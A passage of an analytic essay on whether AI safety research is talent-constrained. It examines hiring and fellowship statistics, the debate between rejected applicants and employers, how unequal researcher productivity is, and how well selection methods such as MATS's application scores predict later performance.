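Reposted job adverts are another kind of evidence. In a 2025 discussion, a recruiter whose organisation had published about 3,000 jobs between 2021 and 2024 said that employers reposted 18% of the roughly 380 high-impact ones and 2.5% of the rest. The high-impact jobs therefore made up about an eighth of the total but about half of the reposts. The recruiter works in animal advocacy, though people sometimes cite the figures in arguments about effective altruist hiring in general. The comparison is also partly circular, because the recruiter counted a job as high-impact partly if it called for skills known to be scarce, and such jobs would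 be harder to fill whatever their impact. An employer may also repost a job because the salary is too low or because few candidates have the right to work in the country. The figures are good evidence that an employer can receive many applications and still fail to fill a post, but they don't show how often this happens in AI safety.

The closest equivalent for AI safety is a survey of 38 leaders of safety organisations, summarised for 80,000 Hours in *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025). The employers had most trouble finding good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who knew about AI. Several thought someone with one to three years of relevant experience might need only an introductory course or a fellowship to be ready for a job outside technical research. Barnes does not say how many people declined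 to answer, and 80,000 Hours has an interest in encouraging applicants.

Senior researchers aren't on that list, although they are usually described as scarce, including by the hiring managers MATS interviewed in 2025. The two findings may be compatible, because many of the 38 leaders probably weren't hiring researchers. But they make it hard to speak of one shortage for the whole field.

### The applicants' objection

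In 2025, rejected applicants began to argue back at length. Ball (2025), in *Is EA still ‘talent-constrained’*, reported applying for about 25 jobs at effective altruist organisations since January. Each attracted hundreds of candidates, and a job at Open Philanthropy attracted more than 1,200. Ball concluded that there were now far more committed people than jobs, and thought that appeals for more of them could start to look like a pyramid scheme. She knew someone with eight years at a leading organisation who was now competing with newcomers for her next job.

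Another applicant noted that technology companies urgently wanted staff during the pandemic, so they expanded quickly and trained people who weren't a perfect fit. If AI safety organisations believe the next five to ten years are critical, the applicant argued, they should do the same. The manager of 80,000 Hours' job board had replied that applicants with excellent credentials often lack the skills and background knowledge a role needs. The applicant answered that any employer with 300 good candidates can insist on those, and that being so selective is a sign that candidates are plentiful. The applicant added that if organisations cannot expand because they lack managers, they should spend money on managers and training before asking for more entrants.

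This is close to the test that Blank and Stigler applied to engineers. They expected employers in a real shortage to give some of the work to less trained people. The argument is serious. An employer in urgent need has to explain why it isn't cheaper to lower the bar and train people, and saying that the bar is high doesn't explain that.

The field does train people, but mostly outside the organisations that later employ them. MATS and similar programmes train people by providing stipends and mentors' time, and the recent growth in places is roughly what the applicants say should happen. Small organisations also can't take on new people as quickly as a large technology company can. A company with thousands of engineers can add several hundred and still have many experienced colleagues for each newcomer. An organisation of 25 people that added 25 more in a year would have only one experienced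 colleague for each.

Employers also disputed what the large numbers of applicants mean. One commenter was sure that at least 800 of the 1,200 applications to Open Philanthropy were careless or automated. An 80,000 Hours employee had run five hiring rounds there, which drew between 91 and 137 applicants each. The employee added that the organization's job board then listed 715 vacancies, too many for each to attract hundreds of people from a movement as small as effective altruism. Ball answered that she had meant all applicants, not only effective altruists, and suspected that the movement's own careers marketing had brought many of them in.

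The most useful reply came from an employer who could name dozens or even hundreds of people they would be keen to hire as researchers, but had much more trouble finding someone who could develop and carry out a research strategy without guidance. Their situation is almost exactly that of the organisation with 400 applicants. The reply supports both the applicants' claim that many good people are going unused and the employers' claim that they can't find the people they need.

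Ball doubted that long searches were worth their cost, at least for ordinary jobs in marketing or fundraising, where she thought an employer could pick a competent person from its professional network. The animal advocacy recruiter objected that a bad hire costs three to five times as much as a hiring round. At that ratio, skipping the round still saves money unless it raises the chance of a bad hire by more than 20 to 33 percentage points. The recruiter's case therefore depends on other losses from a bad hire, such as the work a better candidate would have done. Those losses are likely to be larger in research than in the jobs Ball had in mind, so her experience is weaker evidence about research posts.

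The applicants have much the stronger argument about how appeals are worded. MATS's call for applications for summer 2026 described the risks from unaligned AI as one of the world's most "talent-constrained problems", after a year in which it had accepted about one applicant in 23. 80,000 Hours' staff defended similar language by saying that the problems can be short of people even when the organisations are not. But someone deciding whether to leave a job will naturally take such language to mean that an employer is waiting for them. A commenter compared this to a restaurant that advertises a dish across the city and runs out after the first 50 customers. Appeals could avoid the problem by stating how many places are available.

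Applying can take a lot of time. yeedrag spent about 22 hours on the MATS application, including 13 on questions from individual mentors and three on a work test, and didn't get a place. If every applicant spent that long and 8% were accepted, applicants would spend a total of 275 hours for each place. Most spend less because they drop out or fail earlier. People who give up a promising career and spend a year or more applying lose more. In 2018, a commenter worried that repeated rejection would drive away people the organisations might want later.

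Telling people not to bother applying also does harm. 80,000 Hours knew of people who had not applied for a job because they thought it too competitive, but who did very well when someone found them later. Many others almost did not apply for the same reason, but got the job. The obvious compromise is to publish the number of applicants per place and describe precisely who would be accepted without hesitation. Commenters proposed both in 2018. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) recommends a rejection letter that directs people to other programmes and ways of improving their skills. These measures would not create more posts, but they would address most of the complaint about being misled.

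### What an acceptance rate can show

Imagine three employers that each have 400 applicants, hire five and reject 395.

| Employer | Independent applicants | Useful if supervised | Why it hires only five |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 40 | Few independent applicants, and time to supervise two others |
| B | 50 | 100 | Money for five salaries |
| C | 50 | 100 | Work for five people |

Employer A is short of researchers, B is short of money, and C has everything it needs, yet all three accept 1.25% of applicants. A high rejection rate is therefore no evidence against a shortage of people, as the LessWrong commenter said, but defenders of employers sometimes forget that it is no evidence for one either.

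The acceptance rate also depends on how an employer advertises. In seven main hiring rounds from 2021 and early 2022, the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the effective altruist community, had about 54 applicants for each post and hired around 2% of them. Some outside job boards later carried its advertisement for a product manager, which drew 113 applicants, compared with 52 for a similar post six months earlier. If the Centre hired one person each time, its acceptance rate fell by more than half, but a manager there said that its standard had hardly changed.

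An acceptance rate shows how many people want a place compared with the number available, which is useful to someone deciding whether to apply. The fall at MATS from 33% to 4.3% shows that interest grew much faster than places, so a lack of interest among potential newcomers can't be what keeps the programme from growing. The fall doesn't show whether the people who get in are better or worse than they used to be. In the debate where the MATS figures appeared, a critic insisted that the median participant had got worse, while the organiser said that mentors' ratings and scores on coding tests had improved.

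The share of job offers that are accepted is better evidence of a shortage than the share of applicants who are rejected. An employer that cannot get enough good people at the salary it offers should often lose its first choice. The Centre for Effective Altruism offered seven people one of its main posts and all of them accepted, whereas about half of the offers in a comparison group of fast-growing technology companies led to a hire. Seven offers are very few, and the Centre isn't a research organisation, but it doesn't seem to be losing its preferred candidates to competitors. No comparable figures seem to exist for AI safety research groups, several of which presumably lose candidates to AI companies.

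Unfilled posts and empty fellowship places are better evidence of a shortage than the number of rejections, but they depend on the employer's judgement. Leaving a place empty makes sense only if the next candidate is much worse, or would need more supervision than their work would justify. Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey* covered 25 people at a meeting of effective altruist leaders and seven from other organisations. According to a participant in the 2025 discussion, the median estimate of the difference in value between a respondent's first and second choices was $50,000 for a junior post and $225,000 for a senior one.

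A sceptic in the same discussion thought that these gaps amounted to about a third of the value of a post. The sceptic reasoned that an employer should then be almost indifferent between its first choice working two-thirds of the time and its second choice working full-time for the same pay. It should also be about as happy with its two best candidates and one unfilled post as with its third, fourth and fifth choices. The sceptic found this hard to believe of most jobs, especially junior ones, but accepted that it might be true of some.

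## How much more do the best researchers contribute than the rest?

The LessWrong claim about the top 20 safety researchers depends on how unequal researchers' contributions are. Twenty people out of 620 could do anything from a twentieth to more than half of the field's work. Studies of scientists in other fields narrow that range, but most count papers or citations, which differ between people for many reasons besides ability.

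### What the top 1% produce

In a normal distribution, most people are close to the average, and numbers fall quickly and symmetrically on either side. Adult height is roughly normal because it is the sum of many small influences. When influences multiply instead, they produce a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of very productive people. Its spread, σ, is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of output. With σ = 1, someone one standard deviation above the median produces 2.7 times as much as the median person.

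A power law has an even longer tail. The share of people who produce more than x papers is proportional to 1/x^α, so if α = 2, people with more than 20 papers are a quarter as common as people with more than 10.

If output follows a power law, the top fraction p of people produce a share p^(1 − 1/α) of the total. If it follows a log-normal distribution, they produce a share Φ(σ − z), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is the number of standard deviations above the mean that marks off the top p (2.33 for the top 1%). The last column of the table uses McAleese's count of about 620 technical staff.

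| Distribution of output | Top 1% | Top 0.1% | Top 20 of 620 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 30% of the mean | 1.8% | 0.2% | 5% |
| Log-normal, σ = 0.5 | 3.4% | 0.5% | 9% |
| Log-normal, σ = 1 | 9.2% | 1.8% | 20% |
| Log-normal, σ = 1.5 | 20% | 5.6% | 36% |
| Power law, α = 3 | 4.6% | 1.0% | 10% |
| Power law, α = 2 | 10% | 3.2% | 18% |
| Power law, α = 1.16 | 53% | 39% | 62% |

A distribution is heavy-tailed if a few cases account for a large share of the total. You can't infer from this label alone how much the best researchers contribute, because both log-normals and power laws can give the top 1% anything from a few per cent to most of the output. The parameters matter more than the type of curve, at least in a field of this size. Among a thousand people, a log-normal with σ = 1 and a power law with α = 2 give the top 20 almost the same share, and differ clearly only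 for the top person.

Real data vary just as widely. Daniel and Todd, in *How much does performance differ between people?*, reviewed studies from several disciplines and found that the top 1% accounted for between 4% and over 80% of the total on heavy-tailed measures. The highest figure was for founders' equity in companies backed by the start-up investor Y Combinator. For moderately complex jobs such as cooking, where output is roughly normally distributed, they put the top 1%'s share at 3.7%, which they note is close to the 4.0% of papers that the most prolific 1% of scientists write.

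The 3.7% looks like a mistake. In the paper's own tables, the standard deviation of output in these jobs is 32% of the mean, which implies that the top 1% produce about 1.85% of the output, exactly half the stated figure. The worker at the 99th percentile produces only 1.7 times as much as the median worker. So papers are about twice as concentrated among the top 1% as the output of cooks.

### Counting publications

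In 1926 Alfred Lotka found that the number of scientists with n papers is roughly proportional to 1/n², a pattern now called Lotka's law. For every 100 authors with one paper, about 25 have two, 11 have three and one has ten. About 61% of authors have only one. The top 1% of authors write about 19% of all papers if nobody writes more than 100, and 38% if the limit is 1,000. Much of this inequality is between people who stay in research and people who publish once and leave.

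William Shockley, who won a Nobel Prize for the transistor and later promoted eugenics, compared people who were all working in research laboratories. Shockley (1957), in *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories*, found that some published at least fifty times as fast as others. According to *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot*, a blog post by an ecologist, the distribution was log-normal, and Shockley explained it with a list of eight things that a researcher has to do to publish a paper:

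1. think of a good problem
2. work on it
3. recognise a worthwhile result
4. decide when to stop and write up
5. write adequately
6. profit from criticism
7. submit the paper to a journal
8. persist in making changes

If the rate of publication is proportional to the product of these eight abilities, someone 50% better than average at each will publish 1.5^8, or about 26, times as much as the average researcher. If the rate were proportional to their sum, the same person would publish 50% more.

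The example is extreme. If each ability is literally the chance of clearing a hurdle, someone can be 50% better than average only if the average researcher fails at least a third of the time. An average researcher who failed that often at all eight hurdles would finish fewer than 4% of projects. Output is also more unequal if the same people are good at everything. Suppose each ability has a σ of 0.2, so that someone one standard deviation above the median is 22% better at it. If the eight abilities are independent, output has a σ of 0.57 and the top 1% of researchers write 3.9% of the papers. If they are perfectly correlated, σ is 1.6 and the top 1% write 23%.

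The truth is presumably in between. Daniel and Todd note that people who do well at one cognitive task tend to do well at others. They also report that psychologists who have compared the two models mostly find that the effects of employees' traits add rather than multiply. But that evidence comes largely from ordinary jobs, and nobody seems to have made the comparison for researchers.

### Does the choice of measure create the tail?

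O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012), in *The Best and the Rest*, challenged the assumption, common in personnel research, that individual performance follows a normal curve. They assembled 198 samples covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes, including 490,185 academic authors in 54 fields. O'Boyle and Aguinis counted each author's articles between January 2000 and June 2009 in the field's five most influential journals. A power law fitted better than a normal curve in every field. In agriculture, a normal curve would have put about 35 of the 25,006 authors at ten or more articles, but 460 had that many.

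The normal curve was unlikely to fit these data because it is symmetrical, while the study included only authors with at least one article in these journals, and the average was about two. Suppose 1,000 equally able researchers publish in such journals at random, each averaging half an article over the period. About 300 will have one article, 76 will have two, 13 will have three, and perhaps two will have more. The other 600 or so will have none and won't appear in the data. Equally able researchers can therefore produce a histogram that falls away much like a power law.

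But this kind of chance can't explain the most prolific authors. If all the agricultural authors had been equally productive and published at random, probably none would have reached ten articles.

The case for a power law in particular is weaker. Daniel and Todd cite a re-examination of 24 data sets in which earlier papers had claimed to find one. Only one data set could be confidently attributed to a power law rather than a log-normal or some other heavy-tailed distribution. O'Boyle and Aguinis compared the power law only with the normal curve.

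*On the Distribution of Job Performance* (Beck, Beatty and Sackett, 2014) argued that the extreme tails may have come from the measures that O'Boyle and Aguinis chose. It set out seven conditions that a measure should meet before anyone uses it to draw conclusions about job performance, including that it should reflect what people do and combine many separate actions. Award nominations, which O'Boyle and Aguinis used for entertainers, seem to do badly on both conditions because they depend on what judges think and are rare.

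Basketball shows how much the choice of measure matters. One of O'Boyle and Aguinis's measures was the total career points of NBA players. But Daniel and Todd list points per minute on court, from Beck and colleagues' paper, among the measures without a heavy tail. Better players get more minutes in each game and play more seasons, so a modest advantage in skill can become a very large one in career points.

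Successful researchers likewise get more students, more computing time and longer careers. If the thing counted is valuable, career totals are the right measure of what someone has contributed, but they are a poor measure of how much better that person is at research.

### Luck, prestige and shared credit

A 2016 study by Sinatra and colleagues, on which Daniel and Todd rely heavily, tried to separate luck from lasting differences between people. It covered 2,887 physicists with long publishing careers. In its model, a paper's citations are the product of a personal factor, Q, which stays the same throughout a career, and a random factor that is new for each paper. The top 1% of physicists wrote 4.0% of all papers and received 7.2% of all citations, about seven times the average per person. The top 1% by Q had only 3.1% of the total Q, so they could expect about three times the average number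 of citations for each paper.

The fitted model implies that luck accounts for about four-fifths of the variation in citations between individual papers (on a logarithmic scale). Over a career, luck mostly averages out. It would account for about a fifth of the variation in citations per paper among physicists with 28 papers, which was typical of the sample, but about two-thirds among people with three. Most AI safety researchers joined the field after 2017, so many of their records must still be short. Luck may also average out more slowly than the model implies, because a later study found that scientists' most successful papers tend to come in streaks.

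Daniel and Todd call Q an "ability factor", but it includes anything that raises a person's citations throughout a career, such as a well-known university or a popular subfield. Prestige can also build on itself, which sociologists call the Matthew effect. Suppose two equally good papers start with one citation each, and each new citation goes to one of them with a probability proportional to the citations it already has. In the long run every split is equally likely, so half the time one paper ends up with at least three times as many citations as the other. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), a summary of the same review, acknowledges that citations could be heavy-tailed for this reason even if scientific ability is not.

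Senior authors can also get credit for their teams' work. O'Boyle and Aguinis gave every co-author full credit for an article. If ten junior researchers each write one paper with the same supervisor, the supervisor gets credit for ten papers and each junior for one. Splitting the credit equally gives the supervisor five papers and each junior half a paper, so the ratio is still ten to one, even if the supervisor did only a twentieth of the work on each. Heavy tails do remain after credit is split. Among scientists with at least the equivalent of one single-authored paper in the journal Nature, the top 1% had 14% of the papers when credit was split among co-authors.

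Daniel and Todd became a little less confident that people's expected performance is often extremely unequal. They still thought large, partly predictable differences were common in complex work, and that science had the clearest evidence for them. That seems fair, because the physicists' data are hard to explain if everyone is equally good, but suggest differences in ability several times smaller than the fifty-fold gap in Shockley's publication counts.

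### How unequal is AI safety?

Nobody seems to have measured how concentrated papers, citations or research agendas are among AI safety researchers. In its advice on careers in building the field, 80,000 Hours says that talent is often heavy-tailed and that top performers are considerably more productive than their peers, but it gives no figures for AI safety.

If technical AI safety were as unequal as long-career physics, its top 20 people would write about 10% of the papers and receive about 16% of the citations, which is three to five times the average per person. The other 600 would still produce most of the work. For the top 20 to do half of it, they would have to produce about 15 times the field's average per person. Under a log-normal distribution, this would need a σ of about 1.85, compared with roughly 0.6 for the physicists' papers and 0.9 for their citations.

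Contributions in AI safety could be more unequal than this. The study of physicists left out people with short careers, whereas McAleese's count includes newcomers. Choosing a good research question may also matter more in a young field, because many other people then work on it, and paper counts may reflect little of the contribution of the person who chose it. Daniel and Todd wonder whether researchers in fields without established methods, perhaps including parts of AI safety, must perform above some threshold to have any impact. If so, the value of people's work is more unequal than their output.

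Employers' opinions are the closest thing to direct evidence. But the dollar values in the 2018 survey of effective altruist organisations compared senior hires with junior ones, so they are little help in estimating how much more the best senior researchers contribute than typical senior researchers.

Even an accurate citation count would be a poor guide to who has reduced risk. An evaluation that persuades a company to delay a dangerous model might stay confidential and never be cited, while a widely cited technique might mainly help companies build more capable systems. According to 80,000 Hours, some people think the field has done more harm than good so far, for example by drawing attention to AI's economic potential and so speeding up its development. Citation counts can't be negative, so they can't distinguish a researcher who did a lot of good from one who did a lot of harm.

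A more useful study would start with decisions that plausibly made AI systems safer, such as a change to a company's safeguards, and trace which research and people influenced them. This would take a lot of work, and people would disagree about which decisions to include. But it would test the claim about the top 20 much more directly than publication counts do.

### The people top researchers depend on

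One reply to talk of a top 20 is that a field also needs people to run experiments, check results and manage projects. Some evidence suggests that employers value this work. In interviews about hiring, staff at the large AI companies were most enthusiastic about experienced experimenters with a strong machine learning background, because their safety teams had a large backlog of experiments. 80,000 Hours reports that experienced staff sometimes have to manage others, even when they would be more useful doing something else, because there are few seasoned managers. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of about three years of posts on hiring, also found too few senior people to mentor newcomers.

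Supporting roles can be hard to fill even at organizations that attract many applicants. One round of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's fellowship drew thousands of applications. But when the institute looked for someone to help run the fellowship, it heard from only a few qualified people, according to 80,000 Hours.

Shockley's model partly supports the reply. Someone who is 50% better than average at seven of the eight tasks, but only a tenth as good as average at writing, will publish 1.7 times as much as the average researcher. If a colleague of average ability takes over the writing, the figure rises to 17 times. Someone counting publications might credit all of this to the more famous of the two. Daniel and Todd also mention *Chasing Stars*, in which Boris Groysberg argues that performance depends more on a person's firm than people usually assume.

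But depending on others doesn't make someone easy to replace. If a project would fail without its lead and also without its engineer, each could claim the whole result, so asking what percentage each contributed makes little sense. A more useful question is how much the project would lose if a typical person took over one of the jobs. Suppose a research lead's choice of questions makes everyone on the team 50% more productive. With ten researchers, that is worth as much as five extra people, but with only one, the same ability is worth half a person.

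The same reasoning applies to the people who check the work. If fatal errors ruin 20% of a team's projects and a good checker reduces this to 5%, the team produces about 19% more usable work. If that team's research is worth ten times as much as another team's, the checker's contribution is also worth ten times as much as it would be on the other team. A field with very unequal researchers would therefore have more reason to find excellent engineers, checkers and managers, at least for its strongest teams.

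## Can the best researchers be identified in advance?

The critic in the LessWrong exchange thought that nobody can recognise top researchers until they have worked for about five years, perhaps ten, but the field funds newcomers for only one or two. If so, some of the best future researchers presumably leave before anyone can recognise them, and the field should support many people for much longer.

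The claim about short funding is roughly right for fellowships. MATS's *Autumn 2026* describes a ten-week programme, after which fellows can apply for another 6 to 12 months of funding. MATS says about 75% of fellows continue into an extension. A newcomer who gets both has roughly 8 to 14 months to find a job or another grant.

### The figure of five to ten years

The critic gave no source for the figure, and the field's history provides little evidence for it. The field was tiny in 2017, so few of the people working in it by late 2024 had been there for even seven years. MATS began in 2021–22, so none of its alumni had yet had five years to prove themselves. Any who had already become leading researchers would be counterexamples, and the rest might still do so.

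To test this properly, someone would need to ask several senior researchers to independently name the current top 20, then find out when each person named entered the field and when a well-informed colleague would first have predicted their success. Nobody seems to have done this.

Kidd, who runs MATS, thinks that producing a researcher takes a long time, that many people drop out, and that newcomers often need an apprenticeship with one of a small number of mentors. If so, the five years are largely training time, and a longer grant without a mentor might achieve little.

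Funders can also decide whether to pay for another year before they are sure how good a researcher is. They only need a better idea than before of who is likely to do well. So the critic's case depends more on how much anyone can tell about a researcher after one or two years than on when the researcher's quality becomes obvious.

### How accurate predictions need to be

Predictive validity is the correlation between a selection score and later performance. It is 0 if the scores are useless and 1 if they predict performance perfectly. Suppose 2,200 people apply for a fellowship, about as many as applied to MATS for summer 2026, and it admits the 110 (5%) with the highest scores. Suppose also that scores and later performance are both normally distributed.

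The people admitted score an average of 2.06 standard deviations above the mean. If validity is 0.5, their average performance is half as far above it, at 1.03 standard deviations, or about the 85th percentile of applicants. That is a good result for the fellowship, but it admits only eight of the 22 applicants who would turn out to be in the best 1%.

| Validity | Average performance of those admitted, if 5% get in | Share of the best 1% admitted, if 5% get in | Share of the best 1% admitted, if 20% get in |
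|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | average | 5% | 20% |
| 0.2 | +0.41 standard deviations | 13% | 38% |
| 0.3 | +0.62 | 19% | 48% |
| 0.5 | +1.03 | 36% | 71% |
| 0.7 | +1.44 | 61% | 92% |

These figures give some support to both sides of the dispute. With a validity of 0.5, about 7% of the people admitted are in the best 1%, compared with 1% of all applicants, so the scores are very informative. But most of the best people are turned away, which matters more when researchers' output is more unequal.

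### Hiring methods and grant reviews

In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues used earlier reviews of the evidence to re-estimate the validity of common hiring methods, meaning how well they predict job performance. Structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same questions, had the highest validity, at 0.42. The figure was 0.40 for tests of job knowledge, 0.33 for work samples, 0.31 for tests of general cognitive ability and 0.19 for unstructured interviews. A well-known 1998 review had put work samples at 0.54 and cognitive tests at 0.51. Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier researchers had overcorrected for range restriction.

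Range restriction arises because employers can compare scores with performance only for the people they hired, whose scores are mostly high. In the fellowship example, a score that correlates at 0.5 with performance among all applicants would correlate at only 0.21 among the 110 admitted. Researchers usually adjust such figures upwards, but they often have to guess by how much.

Employers can predict performance better by combining methods. If scores on a structured interview and a work sample correlated at 0.3, the two together would have a validity of about 0.47, so the 0.5 in the example is about as good as ordinary hiring gets. Most of the studies covered ordinary jobs and measured performance by supervisors' ratings, and performance in original research may well be harder to predict.

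Range restriction has caused confusion in effective altruism too. McCurdy and Woodside, who helped run a selective student fellowship at Yale, noticed that a couple of people who had barely got in later became extremely engaged. They checked the application scores and found no correlation with later engagement. In a reply to their post, *Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive*, a commenter pointed out that scores on the GRE, a standardised test, usually don't predict success among the students a graduate school admits. This doesn't show the school could ignore the test, because the comparison leaves out the applicants it rejected. The Yale study also measured involvement in a student group, which may have little to do with research ability.

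*Admissions to MD-PhD programs*, by Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues, is a much larger study with the same weakness. It used data on 4,659 alumni of American programmes that train doctors to do research, and on 593 graduates of two of them. Grades, admission test scores and the other metrics in the study did not predict performance during training, later research effort or type of workplace. But everyone in the data had already been admitted to a competitive programme. The finding is therefore a good reason not to use small differences in grades to choose between strong applicants, but it is weak support for ignoring grades altogether.

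Grant reviewers have more evidence to judge by, because they see a detailed plan and usually a track record. In 2015 Danielle Li and Leila Agha examined more than 130,000 projects that the US National Institutes of Health had funded. Projects with review scores one standard deviation worse led to about 7% fewer publications and 15% fewer citations, after allowing for the applicants' previous work. A year later Ferric Fang and colleagues found that among projects with scores in the best fifth, the scores predicted productivity poorly.

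These results are compatible. Reviewers seem able to tell strong proposals from mediocre ones, but not to rank the strong ones. A 2018 experiment by Elizabeth Pier and colleagues is consistent with this. They asked 43 reviewers to assess 25 applications, all of which had eventually won funding. Two reviewers' ratings of the same application were no more alike than their ratings of different ones.

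### Early promise and later careers

Mathematics has perhaps the best evidence that an early test can predict research. In a 2020 paper, Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaule studied people who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad as teenagers between 1981 and 2000. Each extra point, out of a possible 42, was associated with 2.6% more publications in mathematics and 4.5% more citations, so ten extra points would correspond to about 29% more publications and 55% more citations. Gold medallists were also 50 times as likely as people with doctorates from the ten best programmes to win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

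A mathematical olympiad, a two-day exam taken before university, can predict achievement decades later, even among people who are nearly all exceptional. AI safety has no comparable exam. Olympiad problems are also more like mathematical research than a coding test is like choosing a research question about AI systems.

Agarwal and Gaule found that mathematics olympiad contestants from low-income countries went on to publish about a third less than contestants from rich countries with the same scores. The olympiad had identified their talent, but many of them lacked the opportunity, or perhaps the desire, to become mathematicians.

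A 2025 review by Arne Güllich and colleagues suggests that early performance is a poor guide to who will excel as an adult. It drew on data about nearly 35,000 adult top performers, including Nobel laureates, Olympic champions, chess players and composers. The top young performers and the top adult performers were roughly 90% different people.

This pattern is consistent with a fairly strong correlation between early and adult performance, so it doesn't show that early promise means little. Suppose that the young stars are the best 1% of their age group, the adult stars are the best 1% of adults, and 10% of the young stars become adult stars. A young star is then ten times as likely as the average person to become an adult star. If performance is normally distributed, the correlation is about 0.44, which is higher than the validity of any hiring method in Sackett and colleagues' list. Recruiting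 only young stars would still miss 90% of the adult stars.

The critic could also cite the study of physicists' careers by Sinatra and colleagues, which found that a physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to fall anywhere in the sequence of their papers. Half of the physicists had therefore not yet written their most-cited paper when they were halfway through their output. If AI safety is similar, some people will do nothing remarkable for years and then produce something important.

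But the study also gives a reason to think early work is informative, because the personal factor Q in its model stays constant throughout a scientist's career. With the model's fitted values, the correlation between Q and citations (on a logarithmic scale) is about 0.4 for a scientist's first paper, 0.6 for the average of their first three and 0.8 for the average of their first ten. A newcomer could finish three papers in two years, so a funder might know a fair amount about the newcomer's Q by then.

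In practice the funder would know less. Sinatra and colleagues counted the citations papers had collected after ten years, but a funder has to judge a new paper by reading it. A newcomer's first papers may also owe a lot to the mentor who suggested the questions.

### MATS's selection records

The most detailed evidence from AI safety itself is an analysis, dated 10 May 2026, of how well MATS selected its fellows (MATS, 2026). MATS appears to have published it, since it uses application records and mentors' ratings that only MATS would hold, and makes recommendations for the programme's next selection round. However, it names no author and is on a separate website from MATS's own. Notes left in the text suggest that an AI coding assistant may have done some of the work.

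The analysis consists of 31 short reports, and their figures don't always match. For one question, the detailed report gives samples of 57, 67 and 55 fellows from three cohorts, but the summary in MATS's *Part C — Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* gives 37, 58 and 55. The broad findings are therefore more trustworthy than the exact numbers.

For summer 2026, MATS used a language model to grade the written applications. For technical applicants, research skills counted for half of the score, technical ability for 35% and soft skills for 15%. According to MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 804 of the 2,203 applicants got through to the mentors, who put 189 on their ranked lists. MATS made 126 offers, 5.7% of the number who applied.

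The scores moderately predicted which applicants the mentors wanted. MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports that, in a random pair of technical applicants, one ranked by a mentor and one ranked by nobody, the ranked applicant had the higher score 82% of the time (chance would give 50%). Much of this was because people with low scores mostly never reached the mentors. Among applicants who did, the figure was 68%. MATS also let through 14 people because of their coding test results. Mentors ranked five of them, but none of the 14 lowest scorers among those admitted to the stage in the normal way.

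Mentors' choices are still only predictions. The fellows who started in summer 2026 had no ratings yet, but MATS could compare application data with mentors' ratings of three earlier cohorts. The ratings covered domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its aims.

The clearest result concerns CodeSignal, a commercial coding test. In each of the three cohorts, successful applicants outscored unsuccessful ones 70% to 78% of the time. But according to MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, fellows' scores had correlations of −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02 with mentors' ratings. MATS concluded that it should give the test less weight or drop it.

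That is probably right, although selection makes the test look worse than it is. Applicants with low coding scores presumably got in only if something else in their application was impressive, which lowers the correlation among fellows. Suppose admission decisions as a whole had a validity of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.4 with coding scores, which roughly fits MATS's figures. A test with a true validity of 0.16 would then show no correlation at all among fellows. So the test may be slightly useful, but a true validity much above 0.2 would be hard to reconcile with the three results.

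MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combined the coding test with education, experience and, for the two later cohorts, reviewers' scores for qualities such as research independence. Together they accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings across the three cohorts. MATS summarises this as less than 25%, but two of the three figures are higher.

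The lower summary may be closer to the truth, though, because a formula with many inputs fits a small group partly by luck. The formula for the first cohort seems to have had five inputs, and those for the later cohorts nine. After the standard adjustment for this, the shares fall to about zero, 23% and 12%. The last two correspond to validities of roughly 0.5 and 0.35, which might be higher if MATS could include the people it rejected. But MATS fitted each formula after seeing the ratings, and a formula chosen in advance would have done worse.

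MATS also had one outside check on its main application score. For summer 2026, 87 applicants took a five-hour research engineering test for a group of mentors from Anthropic and OpenAI. MATS's *A8 — Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports a correlation of only 0.05 between the application score and the test results. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.17 to 0.26, and all 87 had already passed several stages, so the score could still predict results moderately well among all applicants.

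Predictions of later publication looked better, but MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?* fitted its formulas to as few as 21 people and tested them on the same people, which can produce impressive figures even from random data.

Changes in the selection process don't seem to have made much difference to mentors' ratings. The average ratings for four successive cohorts in MATS's *C4 — Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* were 7.2, 7.3, 7.2 and 7.5 out of ten. But mentors may compare each fellow with others they have seen recently, so similar ratings don't settle the earlier argument about whether participants have got better or worse.

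### What three months with a mentor can reveal

A fellowship should be a better test than an application, since the mentor sees the person at work. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who valued this kind of evidence above credentials, interviews and publications. But some thought three months was often too short to tell independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision.

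The best researchers are hard to identify during a fellowship partly because a mentor may suggest the question, notice when an experiment is going nowhere and say what to try next. A fellow who could have done the work alone and one who needed every hint can therefore produce equally good papers, and the difference between them becomes visible only when the help stops.

MATS can also look for independence in the research plans that fellows write during the programme, which reviewers score. According to MATS's *D6 — Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, these scores had correlations of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 with mentors' ratings in three successive cohorts, and almost none with later publications. Planning research and carrying it out may be different abilities. If they aren't, at least one set of assessors can't have been measuring research ability very well.

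The mentors' ratings are also flawed. Mentors who rate someone highly on one of the four qualities tend to rate them highly on the others. In MATS's *D5 — Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, a single overall impression accounted for at least 60% of the variation. Mentors also rate people they chose themselves, and may not want to admit a mistake. Any error in the ratings makes application scores look less predictive than they are, so rating errors may explain some of the weak correlations at MATS.

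This evidence doesn't show that five years is the right period. After its summer 2023 programme, MATS thought it plausible that the top one to five participants accounted for most of the programme's impact, and that a participant's research and career were difficult to judge until 3 to 12 months afterwards. This is an organiser's impression, and it concerns the programme's impact more than participants' eventual rank, but it suggests that a lot becomes clearer in the first year after a fellowship.

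### Short trials and better references

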